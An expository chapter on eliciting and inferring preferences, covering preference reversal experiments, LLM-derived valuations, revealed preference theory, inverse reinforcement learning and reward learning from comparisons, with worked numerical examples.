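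The two approaches can disagree about when to stop. Suppose that, judging from past customers' answers, *h* has a 95% chance of being above 0.7, and that the values within each side of 0.7 are equally likely. The main road has an average utility of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.79, and asking about *h* would raise this only to 0.795. Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program might reasonably skip the question and take the main road. A program that minimizes the largest regret would still ask, because the range of *h* has not changed. The extra question helps the unusual customer who hates lateness, but most customers would have been just as happy without it.

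Recent systems combine these ideas with language models, so that people can answer in ordinary words. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), Kunal Handa and co-authors use a language model to identify the features that may matter and to phrase the questions. A separate probabilistic model tracks how much the person cares about each feature and picks the most informative comparison. In their user studies, the combination predicted preferences better than either part alone.

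*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang et al., 2025) applies a similar approach to auctions where people bid on bundles of goods. With *n* goods there are 2ⁿ − 1 bundles, so 20 goods would require more than a million valuations. The best design used a language model to infer values from a bidder's descriptions, and it reached nearly efficient allocations with about a fifth as many questions as a standard method. The bidders in these tests were also language models, and real bidders may be less patient and less consistent.

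## Do different ways of measuring a preference give the same answer?

If a person already has a preference, it shouldn't matter how an experimenter asks about it. Two procedures meant to reveal the same preference should rank the options in the same order, which psychologists call procedure invariance. For example, someone who chooses bet A over bet B should also ask a higher price to sell A. The lowest price they would accept for a bet is as good to them as the bet itself, so if they prefer A to B, they must also prefer A's price to B's, and A's price must be higher. This argument assumes that their preferences are transitive and that they prefer more money to less, but not that they maximize expected utility.

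### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people pay most attention to probabilities when they choose and to prizes when they name a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as these:

- Safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
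- Riskier bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets pay almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. The table shows how often people in each experiment priced the bet they had rejected above the one they had chosen.

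| People | Price requested | Money | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure for the 14 people who played for real money, and drew the offers with a roulette wheel. Each person saw every pair and every bet three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one.

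Simple carelessness doesn't explain the results. Suppose people truly prefer the safer bet in a proportion *p* of cases, but sometimes give the opposite preference by mistake when choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0.295 to fit the first experiment. But *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half, so no error rates fit the data.

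A student with such preferences is vulnerable to a money pump. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcripts, a student had chosen the safer bet all three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the riskier bet at 550. An experimenter could sell this student the riskier bet for 550 points, exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400. The student would lose 150 points each round without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two insisted that their original answers were how they felt.

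The effect isn't limited to students. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lost money on average.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected reversals to disappear, or at least become much rarer, with stronger incentives and stricter controls. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". But the reversals persisted, and Grether and Plott concluded that incentives had made them more common. This increase is less certain than the persistence of reversals. A reversal rate like the one in the table is a share of the choices for the safer bet, so it can rise because fewer people choose that bet, even if the number of reversals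 stays the same.

### Buying and selling prices

The prices people name also depend on whether they own the bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students selling the riskier bets asked for $3.56 more than the average payout. In the second, people offered to buy riskier bets for 4 cents less than the average payout. For the safer bets, selling prices were 7 cents below the average payout and buying prices were 44 cents below. The two experiments used different people and different bets, and the stakes were generally smaller in the second, so these figures don't measure the gap precisely. But earlier studies had also found that people ask more to sell a bet than they would pay for it.

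Expected utility allows a gap, because a seller who owns a bet is slightly richer than a buyer who doesn't. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their total wealth, and they have $100 in cash. If they also own a ticket with an even chance of winning $100, their expected utility is 0.5√200 + 0.5√100 ≈ 12.07. This is the utility of $145.71, so they would sell the ticket for $45.71 or more. If they don't own the ticket, the most they would pay for it is the price *b* that solves

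0.5√(200 − *b*) + 0.5√(100 − *b*) = √100,

which is $43.75. With $10,000 in cash instead of $100, both prices are about $49.94 and differ by less than a tenth of a cent. So if utility depends on total wealth in this way, a large gap over a small bet needs another explanation. One is loss aversion, in which owners count giving up the bet as a loss and give losses more weight than equal gains. Another is that people habitually ask for more than their minimum when they sell.

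The gap also weakens the money pump, which uses the student's selling price as a buying price. Someone who wouldn't sell the riskier bet for less than 550 points might still refuse to pay 550 for it.

### Circular choices or inconsistent prices?

A reversal could mean that a person's choices are circular, or that their prices don't match their choices. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished these possibilities by also asking people to compare each bet with a guaranteed sum of money. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one but prices the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $7. We then ask them to choose between each bet and a guaranteed $5.

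| Riskier bet or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | $5 | Circular choices |
| $5 | $5 | Riskier bet overpriced |
| Riskier bet | Safer bet | Safer bet underpriced |
| $5 | Safer bet | Both mispriced |

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) report in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that Tversky and colleagues attributed only about 5–10% of preference reversals to circular choices and most of them to overpricing the riskier bet. Loomes and Pogrebna saw two weaknesses in the evidence. Payments depended only on which bet a person priced higher, so people had little reason to price the bets accurately. Using a few preset sums can also miss circular preferences, because a person's circular preferences show up only when the sum falls in the right range for that person.

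Loomes and Pogrebna therefore tested a range of sums. Their riskier bet had a 25% chance of paying £50, and their safer bet had an 80% chance of paying £12. Each of 184 people chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and a certain sum, four times for every whole number of pounds from £4 to £11. The more often someone chose a bet over the certain sums, the higher the value Loomes and Pogrebna inferred for it. Participants also valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider. This task used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure but didn't mention buying, selling or prices.

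| How the bets were valued | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals | Average value, riskier bet | Average value, safer bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Slider | 117 people | 1 person | £18.32 | £8.87 |

Circular choices therefore account for few of the reversals. Using the slider, 85 people valued the riskier bet at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times. Calling the riskier bet "overpriced" assumes the choices are correct, which the experiment can't establish. Loomes and Pogrebna say they are agnostic about which answers, if any, reflect people's true preferences.

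### Why the answers differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people construct their answers in response to the question. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts down too little for the chance of not winning it. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare their probabilities directly. One student explained, "I picked the bet which was more sure to produce some points", but said that the riskier bet's value changed when it was no longer compared with something.

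The second experiment supports this account. Across its 49 pairs of bets, people were more likely to price the riskier bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of prizes was almost uncorrelated with their choices (−0.03). Insufficient adjustment would also explain why Loomes and Pogrebna's slider inflated the value of a bet with a £50 prize far more than that of a bet with a £12 prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic didn't think such shortcuts were necessarily irrational, because the shortcuts save effort and few people outside a laboratory face someone trying to exploit them.

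Another explanation is that the pricing procedure fails even if people answer carefully. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that the design used in many of the experiments reveals what a bet is worth to someone if and only if their preferences fit expected utility. Suppose someone, as in the Allais paradox, prefers $50 for certain to an 80% chance of $70, but prefers a 20% chance of $70 to a 25% chance of $50. In a simplified version of the pricing procedure, there is a one-in-four chance that the experimenter offers them $50 for the first bet, the 80% chance of $70, and otherwise they get nothing.

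This person values the bet at less than $50, say $48. If they honestly ask for $48, they have a 25% chance of receiving $50. If they ask for $51 instead, they have a 25% chance of keeping the bet, and so a 20% chance of winning $70. They prefer the chance at $70, so they overstate the bet's value. Their choices violate independence but are not circular.

This can't be the whole explanation, because reversals were most frequent in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where students wrote down hypothetical prices and nobody drew an offer. Still, an experimenter who uses the procedure to test expected utility is relying on the theory under test.

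Plott later argued that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of repetition, feedback and markets. They still saw reversals in the first round of a second-price auction, where the price depends on the second-best bid rather than the winner's own. But Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether did make reversals less common. This fits Plott's view, though traders may also learn what other people ask and copy it. It would be better evidence of a stable preference if the same person reached the same ranking after practising in quite different settings.

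Random variation in people's choices explains some inconsistencies, and it can make circular choices more common in one direction than the other even if nobody has circular preferences. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, 100 people are on average indifferent between the two bets, but their choices about the riskier bet vary more. When offered a guaranteed sum slightly above what the bets are worth to them, they choose the riskier bet 27% of the time and the safer bet 7% of the time. By chance alone, about 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 12.6% will make circular choices in the usual direction, and only 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5 = 2.6% in the opposite direction.

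In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober use an example to show how variation can look like inconsistency. A student suggests meeting places to a professor, two at a time, and the professor picks one. The professor chooses the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. These preferences look circular, but the professor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so the ranking on any given day is transitive.

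If someone has a transitive ranking at every moment, even one that changes, then their choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For the professor, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. A colleague who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, scores 1.1 and can't be choosing by distance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested many sets of human and animal choices against this condition and found no more violations than they would expect by chance. Their method assumes that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice, which would be false if, for example, people kept one ranking for a whole session. Birnbaum (2011) contrasts this method with an alternative in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*.

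Regenwetter and colleagues' result supports the idea that choices come from utilities, but it concerns only choices. Random variation in choices can't explain why the same people valued a bet at £6.55 by one method and £18.32 by another. Collins and James attribute reversals to both random choice and the type of response the experimenter asks for.

### Language models judging what a person would pay

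Some recommendation programs ask a language model to turn a person's description of what they want into numbers. In July 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether such numbers fit a single utility function in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models short descriptions of people, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare. They asked the models for the most that the person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

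Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $360. A model answers that the traveller would pay up to $400 for A and $500 for B. Buying A would leave the traveller $100 better off and buying B $140, so B is better by $40. We can check this in two ways:

- Compare the types of question. Asked directly, the model should answer that B could cost $40 more before the traveller was indifferent. If it answers $15, the two methods disagree by $25, or 7.6% of the average listed price. If it answers that B would have to be $10 cheaper, the preferred flight has changed from B to A.
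- Compare a direct answer with a path. If the model answers that flight C is better than A by $25 and B is better than C by $30, then B should be better than A by $55. A direct answer of $40 would be off by $15.

Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers. They used three descriptions for each of three markets (flights, apartments and hotels), which gave nine groups of questions per model. For each group, they found the item values that best fitted all the averages and tested whether the remaining misfit was larger than random variation would produce.

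| Model | Groups inconsistent with one utility (of 9) | Average misfit for hotels | Question types disagreed (of 48) | Preferred offer changed (of 48) | Paths disagreed (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 19.9% of price | 41 | 6 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 18.9% | 37 | 4 | 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 19.2% | 40 | 1 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 23.2% | 31 | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 36.0% | 42 | 5 | 53 |
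| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 44.9% | 20 | 1 | 6 |

For every model, the test rejected the claim that all nine groups were consistent. The type of question changed the preferred offer in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, counting only cases where the two methods clearly favoured different offers. Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest misfit for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect.

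Vague descriptions alone wouldn't cause these results. A model might fill in the traveller's details differently each time, but if it drew them from the same range for every question, the average answers would still agree, because the checks only add and subtract answers.

The misfit was much smaller for flights and apartments, between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price. The larger misfit for hotels doesn't show that the models understand hotels less well, because some of the hotel offers were very unusual. The questions used only three rooms, rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. The hotel fit also had only three adjustable values for 23 average answers, whereas the flight fit had 19 for 38.

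Both checks assume that utility is linear in money, so that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. If this is false, a sensible person can fail them. For example, a traveller with only $450 to spend might name $450 as their limit for either flight. Subtracting the prices makes the $300 flight look $60 better, but the traveller may still prefer the $360 one.

Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, or which type of question better captures what those people want. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to provoke reversals, so the reversal rates in the gambling experiments are not a fair comparison.

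### When two procedures deserve one name

By Bridgman's standard, the slider values and choices in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment shouldn't share a name, because they disagree. People who gave one risky bet a high value on the slider tended to give another risky bet a high value too, with a rank correlation of 0.915 (1 would mean that both bets ranked the people in the same order). But for the same bet, the correlation between slider values and values inferred from choices was only 0.165. Both procedures gave orderly results, so neither produced just noise, but they largely measured different things.

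Two measures can also agree closely on average but rank people differently. For the safer bet, the average slider value was 8% higher than the average value inferred from choices, but the rank correlation between the two measures was just 0.308. A researcher could use either procedure to estimate the group's average for that bet, but not to find out which people valued it most.

An operational definition of utility should therefore specify the procedure, such as "utility inferred from repeated choices between routes". Numbers from another procedure count as a different measure until someone shows that both procedures give the same results. If a delivery company's robot will choose routes for customers, the company has good reason to start from customers' choices between routes, but a company setting a fee for faster delivery needs to know what customers will pay. Governments have the same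 problem when they rank public projects by how much citizens say they would pay for them. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that the top-ranked projects could be ones that the same citizens would not choose.

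## Can preferences be read off behaviour?

The experimenters described so far asked people to choose, rate or name a price. A delivery company more often has only a record of what its customers bought and what it charged them. Economists infer preferences from such records by a method called revealed preference, which assumes that someone who buys one thing when they could have afforded another likes the first at least as much. Programs that learn what people want from their behaviour rely on the same idea and have the same difficulties.

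### Consistent and inconsistent purchases

Samuelson proposed the method in 1938. He wanted to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on choices, without relying on utility, as Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). His restriction, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a customer who buys one bundle of goods when they could afford a second never buys the second when they could afford the first.

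Suppose a customer spends $50 on deliveries in each of two months. An express delivery costs $10 and a standard one $5 in month 1, and the prices are swapped in month 2.

| Bundle | Cost in month 1 | Cost in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4 express, 2 standard | $50 | $40 |
| B: 6 express, 2 standard | $70 | $50 |
| C: 2 express, 4 standard | $40 | $50 |

The customer buys A in month 1. If they buy B in month 2, when they could have had A for $40, they prefer B to A. This is consistent with their first purchase, because B was too expensive in month 1. If they buy C in month 2 instead, their purchases are inconsistent, because they could have afforded either A or C in both months.

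The weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the version that most economists now use, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). GARP forbids any chain in which the customer could have afforded the next bundle at each step and, when buying the last bundle, could have bought the first for strictly less than they spent.

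In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it fits some utility function that increases as the customer gets more of everything. A record fits a utility function if, at each purchase, no affordable bundle had a higher utility than the one the customer bought. Without the requirement that utility increases, every record would fit, because a function could give every bundle the same utility.

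Afriat's theorem also gives a way to construct the utility function. For each month *t*, we look for a utility *uₜ* of that month's purchase and a positive number *λₜ*, which acts as the value of an extra dollar. For every pair of months *s* and *t*, they must satisfy

*uₛ* ≤ *uₜ* + *λₜ* × (cost of purchase *s* at month *t*'s prices − cost of purchase *t* at month *t*'s prices).

For A followed by B, this means u(B) ≤ u(A) + 20*λ₁* and u(A) ≤ u(B) − 10*λ₂*. If u(A) is 0 and both *λ*s are 1, any u(B) between 10 and 20 works. For A followed by C, u(C) ≤ u(A) − 10*λ₁* and u(A) ≤ u(C) − 10*λ₂*, so each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

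With u(B) = 15, we can define the utility of any bundle as the smaller of two numbers: its cost at month 1's prices minus 50, and its cost at month 2's prices minus 35. No bundle the customer could afford in month 1 scores above A's score of 0, and none they could afford in month 2 scores above B's score of 15. Many other functions fit these purchases just as well, so the company can infer little from two months of data about how this customer would rank bundles they have never bought.

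Real records often contain violations, and Afriat later proposed measuring how serious they are. The customer who bought A and then C could each time have had the other bundle for 80% of what they spent, so the violation disappears if we allow for 20% waste. Dembo and colleagues similarly allowed for 5% waste in their experiment.

Passing the test may also mean very little. If prices never change and the customer spends more every month, any record of purchases will pass, because each month's purchases cost more than the customer spent in any earlier month.

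### A pattern of choices or a state of mind?

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a utility function inferred from purchases describes anything beyond the purchases. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish behaviourism, the view that preferences are nothing more than patterns in people's choices, from the claim that economists should test their theories only against those choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are real mental states, which cause choices in combination with beliefs. They can still accept that theories should be tested only against choices, just as an archaeologist who has only pots and pans can have a theory about how their owners lived.

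The usual objection to behaviourism is that people act on false beliefs. Suppose a party guest drinks a glass of poison, thinking it is gin, when there is a glass of water on the same tray. If preferring one drink to another just means choosing it, the guest prefers poison to water. In *Should Irrational Preferences Count*, the economist David Friedman (2006) asks about a similar case, in which someone wants to drink a glass of wine without knowing that it contains cyanide.

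Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, uses the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo would rather elope with her, and he could, but he doesn't know it. Testing his choices for consistency wouldn't reveal the mistake, because he makes no more choices. Hausman concludes that we can infer preferences from choices only if we assume something about beliefs, and beliefs from choices only if we assume something about preferences.

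Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that economists need to know about beliefs, but only to describe the options. On this view, the guest chose "a drink that seems to be gin" over "a drink that seems to be water". A preference can still be a pattern in choices between options described this way. As Beck explains Thoma's account, the description should include a feature if the person would choose differently depending on whether they believed it was present.

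Beck objects that these are the features that the person's motives respond to, and that Thoma has therefore reintroduced motives under another name. But an experimenter could find them without a theory of motives, by changing the label on a harmless glass and seeing whether the guest still drinks. Thoma's rule is therefore usable, although it doesn't explain why the guest cares about the label but not the shape of the glass.

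Thoma's companion paper, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), argues that mentalism also has problems. In an example that Beck discusses, someone drinks coffee on an ordinary day because they like the taste, and tea before an important meeting to stay calm. A consistent utility function has to distinguish "tea before a meeting" from "tea on an ordinary day", but the drinker may never have formed an attitude towards either. Beck replies that a mental state needn't be conscious, and that the preference could be whatever mechanism produces both choices. Guala rejects both views and describes preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different underlying causes. A customer and a robot could then share a preference even if different processes produce their choices.

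Behaviourists also have difficulty with outcomes that an agent cannot choose between. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy can decide whether to propose to Elizabeth but not whether she accepts. To predict whether he will propose, a game theorist needs to know how he ranks being accepted, being refused and not asking. A behaviourist could define his ranking by what he would choose if it were up to him. Hausman points out that hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences, so this definition gives up the main attraction of behaviourism.

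If preferring falafel just means choosing it, the preference can't cause the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, without identifying a cause. For example, a single utility function can account for a year of purchases.

Several patterns may fit the same behaviour, however. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and small ones. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, trying to win the host's approval, or ranking each apple together with the alternatives on the plate. To find out which, Dietrich and List would look for other kinds of evidence, such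 as what the guest says.

An example in Rubinstein and Salant's *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) is harder for behaviourists. Someone always chooses whatever makes them least happy, perhaps because they follow a bad rule of thumb. Their choices pass every test of consistency, so a utility function can fit them and predict what the person will do. But that function ranks outcomes in exactly the reverse order of the person's happiness, and observing more choices wouldn't correct it. Anyone who used it to help this person would pick the outcomes that make them least happy.

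### Choosing the longer pain

People sometimes choose what felt worse. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, in *Back to Bentham?* (1997), distinguish decision utility, which we infer from choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels. They propose measuring how people feel from moment to moment and adding up the results over time. The zero point then matters, because adding 1 to every second's score would favour longer experiences. It matters for the same reason when a robot receives a reward at each step.

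In an experiment that Kahneman and three co-authors published in 1993, 32 people went through two painful trials. In the short one, they held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose gradually to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

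Kahneman and his co-authors explained this by how people remember pain. Memories seem to depend mostly on the worst moment and the last one, and very little on how long the pain lasted. For example, suppose the discomfort is 8 out of 10 for each second at 14°C and 6 for each extra second. The total is 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less unpleasant.

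On this account, people who chose the long trial made a mistake much like the guest's, except that their false belief was about their own past feelings. But people may value more than the sum of their momentary feelings, such as a better ending, the memory they take away, or having coped well. A hiker can reasonably prefer a painful climb to a comfortable stroll. Adding up the feelings from each second also assumes that every second counts equally, whenever it comes. That is a judgement about what is good for people, which no thermometer or rating scale could establish.

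Researchers could tell error from unusual values by explaining the trials before people choose. If someone knows that the long trial contains all of the short one plus 30 more unpleasant seconds, and still wants it, they may value a gentler ending. If they change their mind after the explanation, they were probably relying on a misleading memory.

Many behavioural economists hope to remove such errors from choices and satisfy the preferences that remain. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes this approach for assuming that every person contains a rational agent whose preferences don't depend on context. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, for example, an economist would have to decide whether the slider values or the choices were the error, and it isn't obvious that either was.

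### Inferring a robot's reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) places the method in the tradition of revealed preference.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for the task in 2000. In the simplest case, the program is given the map, the effects of each action, the discount factor and what an expert does in every situation. It assumes that the expert behaves optimally and looks for rewards under which no other action would have a higher expected return than the expert's.

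A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every action then has the same return and is therefore optimal. This is the equivalent of the constant utility function that fits any record of purchases. Afriat could exclude that function by assuming that customers want more of everything, but there is no equally natural assumption about a robot's movements. Ng and Russell instead favoured rewards that make the expert's action better than the next-best one by a large margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This can select the wrong reward, since a real expert may be almost indifferent between two routes.

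Later methods usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the Boltzmann model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common, the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to e^(β × expected utility of *c*). Choices are random when β = 0, and the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1 as β grows. Under this model, if all rewards were zero, the expert would take every action equally often, so an expert who nearly always takes the main road rules this out. But doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people's mistakes are often systematic, such as misjudging small probabilities, which random noise doesn't explain.

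Potential shaping creates another ambiguity. Earlier, it was a harmless way for a designer to alter rewards. For an observer, it means that very different rewards explain the same behaviour. If *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*, the altered reward is

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state (zero where a trip ends).

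Suppose a robot goes from the depot to a bridge and then to the customer's door, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. It gets 10 for reaching the door and nothing for reaching the bridge, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose each move also adds γ times Φ at the new location minus Φ at the old one, where Φ is 5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere. The robot gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for reaching the bridge and 10 − 5 = 5 for going on to the door, so its return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. An observer can't tell from the robot's route whether it gets anything for reaching the bridge.

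If the robot goes back to the depot from the bridge, it loses 5, which after discounting cancels the 4.5 it gained by reaching the bridge. If an engineer copied the reward for reaching the bridge but left out the penalty for leaving it, the robot would have a reason to keep going back and forth.

### Bad planning or an unusual goal?

Ng and Russell assumed that the expert plans well. Without that assumption, an observer can infer even less from behaviour. Suppose a courier sets out along the canal path on a flooded day and loses the parcel. The observer could explain this in at least four ways.

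| Courier's goal | How the courier plans |
|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | Well, but in the false belief that the path is clear |
| Lose the parcel | Well, with true beliefs |
| Deliver the parcel | Always picks the action that is worst for the goal |
| None | Follows fixed habits |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of applying a planning method to a reward. They show that many pairs of method and reward produce the same behaviour, even if we know what the agent would do in every possible situation. Watching the courier's next hundred trips can rule out particular false beliefs, but there will always be a perfect planner with strange goals, and a perfectly bad planner with the opposite goals (Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy person), that would have made the same trips.

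Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. Any program that contains the courier's real goals and planning errors can also compute what the courier does. With a few extra lines, we can turn that program into a perfect planner whose only reward is for doing exactly what the courier does. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more lines. The strange explanations are therefore never much more complicated than the true one, and they may be much simpler, because the true one also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

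People still understand each other reasonably well. They assume that few people want to die, and that someone who looks horrified after drinking something has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a program needs assumptions like these too, because it can't derive them from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried to learn simulated people's biases along with their goals. In one version, the program first practised on tasks whose rewards it already knew. In another, it started from the assumption that people plan almost optimally. Either approach narrows the range of goals and biases that could explain the behaviour, but the second is least reliable where people make the worst mistakes.

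### Learning from comparisons

It is often easier to recognize good behaviour than to demonstrate it. The developers of a chatbot can show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, to predict the raters' choices. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score of answer *y* to question *x*. In comparison *i*, the rater prefers *yᵢ⁺* to *yᵢ⁻*. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of all *n* choices, called the likelihood, is

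*L* = ∏ᵢ 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ⁺*) − *r*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ⁻*))).

Training looks for the scores that make *L* as large as possible, or equivalently make −ln *L* as small as possible:

−ln *L* = ∑ᵢ ln(1 + e^−(*r*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ⁺*) − *r*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ⁻*))).

For example, if raters prefer one answer to another three times out of four, and there are no other comparisons, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one question doesn't change the likelihood, so the comparisons can't show whether a good answer about cooking is better than a good answer about tax.

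A reward model gives each answer one score, so its ranking is always transitive, even if the judgements it was trained on are not. The language models that Ford and colleagues tested in 2026 gave judgements that no single utility function fitted. A developer who trained a reward model on such judgements would still get a consistent ranking.

### What raters expect to happen next

Raters who train robots usually compare short clips, which are partial histories. In 2017, Paul Christiano and co-authors popularized a model that scores a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues that raters also consider what will probably happen after the clip ends. A chess player who likes a clip in which White captures the queen may care only about winning and expect the capture to lead to a win.

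Their main example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose the treasure is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the treasure is five steps to the right. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. Some raters believe the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. They think the robot is two steps from the treasure at the end of clip A, while other raters think it is six steps away.

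| How a rater scores a clip | Believes the grid wraps: A, B | Believes it doesn't: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return: rewards in the clip | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |
| Cumulative advantage: how far the clip's actions fall short of the best ones | 0, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Bootstrapped return: rewards in the clip plus expected future reward | 7, 5 | 3, 5 |

A rater who used the partial return would always choose A, even if it led to a dead end. The other two scores reflect beliefs and lead to the same choices here, but a program learns different things from those choices depending on which score it assumes. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap but the rater thinks it does, and so chooses A. A program that assumes cumulative advantage, knows the real grid and thinks the rater knows it too will conclude that there must be something valuable on the left. With the bootstrapped return, the program learns the reward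 and the rater's expectations as separate functions, so it can attribute the choice to a false expectation.

The two functions can be separated by comparing clips. The rater's preference between clips that differ only in where they end shows what the rater expects from each place, while a preference between clips that reach the same place differently shows the rewards along the way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward learned in this way ranks whole futures as the rater does, even if the rater's expectations are wrong. The proof assumes that the rater imagines the future in the same way for every clip and believes that no clip has a permanent effect. The second assumption is hard to accept for a clip in which a robot kills someone.

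In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give an example in which confusing a means with an end, even slightly, leads an agent to perform very badly by the person's real goals.

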